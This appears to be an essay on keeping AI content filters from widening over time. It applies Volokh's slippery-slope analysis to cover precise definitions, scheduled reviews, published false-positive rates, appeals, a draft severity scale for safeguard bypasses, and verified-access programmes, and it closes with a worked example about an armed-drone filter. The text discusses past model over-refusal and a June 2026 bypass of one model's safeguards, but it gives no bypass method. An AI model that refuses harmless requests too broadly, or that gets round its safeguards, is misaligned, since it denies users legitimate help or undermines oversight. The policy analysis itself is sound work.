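Suppose 70% of a company's managers think a narrow filter is worth having. Some of them, 30% of all managers, also expect it to grow into a broad block that would do more harm than the filter does good. They vote against the filter, so it gets only 40% of the vote and fails. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, where a rule that most people would want on its own fails because enough of them fear what it will lead to.

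The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* uses gun registration as its example. A supporter of gun rights might think registration would help solve some crimes without stopping anyone from defending themselves, and still oppose it because it would make confiscation easier. Volokh thinks this can be reasonable. Registration seems to help the police only modestly, so even a small added risk of confiscation may outweigh the benefit.

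Volokh proposes pairing the rule with a barrier against the outcome people fear. If a constitution protected gun ownership but allowed registration, people who feared confiscation could support registration, or at least oppose it less. If a similar barrier reassured two thirds of the worried managers, the filter would pass with 60% support.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* adds two tools. Courts can let legislatures treat similar cases differently, so that a compromise doesn't expand just because someone calls it unequal. The two sides can also trade concessions, as when a legislature adopts one gun control and relaxes another, so that neither side gains momentum. An AI company could try the second by launching a filter for a new subject on the same day it narrows an old one.

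None of these barriers is secure. People have to trust the courts to uphold the right. Volokh points out that a right can also change attitudes, until judges or voters undo even the modest rule, and he asks whether later legislatures would honour a deal between lobby groups. An AI company's promises are weaker than such a deal because it can usually rewrite its own policy. BT's promise to cancel Cleanfeed didn't stop the film studios. A contract would be firmer: if a school paid for a model on condition that it answered biology coursework, the company would lose money by blocking that coursework.

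Volokh also defends what he calls the ad hominem heuristic, a presumption against modest proposals from people who want radical ones later. A biologist might oppose a narrow filter because its main supporter in the company wants models to stay out of biology altogether. This makes some sense if momentum is the danger, since defeating the filter would make it harder for that supporter to win the broader ban. But if the filter might prevent mass deaths, the biologist would be giving up that protection to weaken a colleague.

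### Limits written into the rule

Precise definitions have a good record of keeping a restricted category from widening. The category of known child abuse images stayed narrow even as companies put the matching technology to other uses. An AI company can also make a filter depend on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5 didn't get the broad biology filter used on Fable 5 because Opus 5 is less capable of the research that worries the company. Opus 5.5 is better at biology and did get a similar filter. This kind of condition spares models that don't need the filter, but if each new model is more capable than the last, nearly all of them will eventually meet the condition.

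For Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find. This restriction should shrink as other models improve, because fewer vulnerabilities will fit that description.

Competition can also loosen restrictions without any such condition. People who disliked Claude 2's refusals in 2024 could use a less restricted chatbot, and later Claude models refused much less. Competitive pressure could explain that change, but so could better training. Competition helps least when only one company's model can do what a user needs, or when a government demands the same block from every company. It can also push companies to drop restrictions they should keep.

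An expiry date forces supporters of a rule to argue for keeping it. Meta's COVID-19 rule lapsed in most places when the emergency ended, but Meta never reviewed the 80 banned claims. A fixed expiry date would be reckless for a filter against biological weapons, because the danger would remain after the filter lapsed. A scheduled review suits that case better. A company could agree to return to a narrower filter after six months unless it can show that the broad one still catches dangerous requests that the narrow one misses.

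### Making mistakes visible

A company could also publish how often it blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* ranks the company's filters by false positives but gives no rates. As of September 2026, false positives were rarest in biology, distillation and frontier AI development. Even a published rate can mislead when harmful requests are rare, so a company should also publish the share of its blocks that are mistakes.

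Anthropic also charges for requests that its filters in those three subjects refuse before the model produces any output. It says charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. But a biologist whose harmless question triggers the filter may have to pay for the refusal. If Anthropic refunded confirmed mistakes, it would have a small financial reason to make fewer.

Users can't object to a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on AI research a day after people learned of them, which is good evidence that disclosure can limit restrictions. It now tells users of its apps when a filter has switched them to another model, and labels the answer with that model's name. But the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of past conversations, so a user may know that something triggered the filter without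 knowing what. More detail would help these users, but also attackers.

Appeals go further because someone has to reconsider the decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, requires them to give reasons when they remove a post. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain for free. According to the European Commission, by early 2026 users had contested about 165 million decisions and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. In the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned just over half of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

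Neither figure is an error rate, because platforms made billions of decisions and people probably contest the ones they expect to win. Still, about 50 million reversals show that appeals correct many mistakes. Appeals do less to stop a rule from spreading, because a platform can restore a post without changing the rule or the filter. The company also has to look for patterns in its reversals. If it reversed 40% of contested blocks about drug side effects and 2% of those about pathogens, it would know where to narrow the filter.

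Appeals also work poorly for AI refusals, because a student who asks what mitochondria do won't wait two days for an answer. Anthropic offers a feedback button and says that reports of incorrect blocks help it narrow its safeguards. Those reports can reveal patterns, but users don't get a decision on their own case. A proper appeal matters more when a company closes someone's account, as Google did to the two fathers.

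Outside audits can help keep a restriction from spreading because auditors can test things that users never see. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security professionals, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. But government testers mostly look for dangerous requests that get through. Unless someone also counts the harmless requests that a filter blocks, every audit finding will be a reason to block more.

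### Grading a bypass before reacting to it

The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 led to a wider filter, even though Anthropic thought the bypass had exposed only routine work. The company's draft severity scale could make a similar response less likely. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Raters score a bypass on added ability, range of attacks, ease of use and ease of discovery, then add up the scores. If the bypass adds nothing to what existing tools can do, they rate it CJS-0, however general or easy it is.

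Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a bypass had gotten a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, it would have been serious. The same bypass would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do what the June bypass unlocked, that bypass should also have rated at or near the bottom of the scale.

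A rating won't restrain anyone unless companies and governments agree beforehand on how to respond to each level. They might fix CJS-0 and CJS-1 faults in the next routine update and reserve emergency blocks for CJS-3 and above.

The draft favours caution, however. Raters may set a level above the calculated score but never below it. One permitted reason for raising it is that the bypass has no quick fix, which is when a company will be tempted to block a whole subject. It would be better to let raters move the level either way, with written reasons. Independent raters would also help, since the company wants to keep selling its model and officials may fear blame for an attack.

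### Letting verified users through

A company can keep a broad block for the public and loosen it for people whose identity or profession it has checked. This is verified access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
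| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide registration details and attest to security measures, which for the upper two levels include background checks. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data. For Mythos models, the default is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists as accepting closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

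Verified users still need separate approval to do security work for clients, and verification doesn't change their access to biology. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations. In an earlier version of the programme's rules, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic reviews every application for the top level with the US government.

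A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research. It could help a drug company whose work the biology filter keeps interrupting, but probably not a student or an amateur.

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to TestingCatalog, individuals can apply through ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses fewer legitimate security tasks than the ordinary model. Organisations give attestations and accept additional contract terms. OpenAI's biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to select institutions. The company acknowledges there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

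Few figures show how many people these programmes serve. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026. The October expansion then opened it to more applicants. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Both numbers are tiny compared with how many people use chatbots.

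### Does verified access protect broad blocks?

Verified access may make a broad default block easier to keep. Security professionals and biologists understand best what a filter gets wrong, and companies have reason to listen to them. Once these experts have access, they have less reason to complain that others don't. This resembles Volokh's example in which a training requirement reduces the number of gun owners and so weakens opposition to the next gun law. The people still blocked include students, hobbyists, and anyone who can't or won't provide ID.

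Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the objection some support. It says the company's generally available models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", and it offers professionals a way around them. Anthropic had written in July that it expected to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it had better controls to limit access to "known good actors". So verification was part of the plan for these tasks from early on, and ordinary users might wait a long time for the default to change.

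But Anthropic cut cybersecurity blocks on its public model again in November, about a month after it expanded the programme. If verification had removed the pressure to narrow the filter, we would expect the cuts to have slowed or stopped. One reduction at one company doesn't settle the matter, but it counts against the strongest version of the objection.

The alternative to verified access may also be no access at all. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners and has since added users in stages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users can steer the model directly. From August 2026, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but they could not ask it for an exploit. That approach could eventually help people who would never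 qualify for verification.

SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI considers it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and thinks access should depend on verification, trust signals and accountability. This is fairer than a private list of favoured partners, but OpenAI still decides which signals to trust. To show that verification isn't an excuse for overbroad refusals to everyone else, a company could publish separate false-positive rates for unverified users. It could also use verified professionals' requests, with their consent, as harmless examples to train a more precise filter for the public.

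### A worked example: a filter for armed drones

Suppose an AI company proposes to block help with attaching weapons to drones. The risk is that it will later block most questions about drones, including those from farmers mapping crops and students building quadcopters. The figures below are invented to illustrate which estimates matter.

To find the mechanism, we can adapt Volokh's questions about whether a first step provides information, tools, experience or legal power that would make the next step easier. This company already runs several filters, so another would add little experience, and its terms of service already let it restrict what it likes. But the new filter would give it labelled examples of drone questions and a tool that recognises them. The company might then be able to block the whole subject by doing little more than lowering the tool's threshold. The most likely trigger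 for that change is an embarrassing bypass of the filter.

Say there is a 30% chance of the broad block within three years if the company adopts the filter, and a 12% chance if it doesn't, because a drone attack could lead it to rush out a broad block anyway. Over those years the narrow filter would prevent $15 million of harm and cost users $3 million in wrong blocks, for a net benefit of $12 million. The broad block would do $100 million of net harm. The slope then costs

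(0.30 − 0.12) × $100 million = $18 million,

so the company should reject the filter if it can't do anything to limit its spread.

To keep the restriction from spreading, the company could define the forbidden help as attaching or releasing weapons, agree in advance that a minor bypass won't change the threshold, and restore the original threshold after a year unless managers justify a new one in writing. Verified access would help less here, because a teenager with a drone kit has no profession to verify. If these measures cost $2 million, the filter's net benefit falls to $10 million, and the company should adopt the filter if the measures keep the added chance of a broad block below ten percentage points. If they reduce the chance of a broad block from 30% to 18%, the added risk costs $6 million and the company has a net gain of $4 million.

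The yearly review could be worthwhile even if it didn't make a broad block any less likely. If it halved the time a broad block lasted, and so halved the harm to $50 million, the expected cost of the slope would be 0.18 × $50 million = $9 million, and the filter would still be barely worth adopting.

The 12% chance of a broad block without the filter is probably the least certain number. If it were really 25%, the filter would add only five percentage points, and the company should adopt it even without brakes. Someone who opposes the filter should therefore explain why the company would be unlikely to block drone questions without it.

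Before launch, the company should also decide what would count as a slide. It could choose 500 harmless drone questions, keep them private, and run them through the filter every month. Say the filter blocks 10 of them at launch and 50 a year later. If the company has released a model that is much better at designing weapons, the new model may be the cause of the increase. If the model's abilities haven't changed, nobody has found a new danger, and the company lowered the threshold after a minor bypass, the first filter has probably helped produce a broader one. If the number stays near 10 despite a few bypasses, the estimate of 30% was probably too high.
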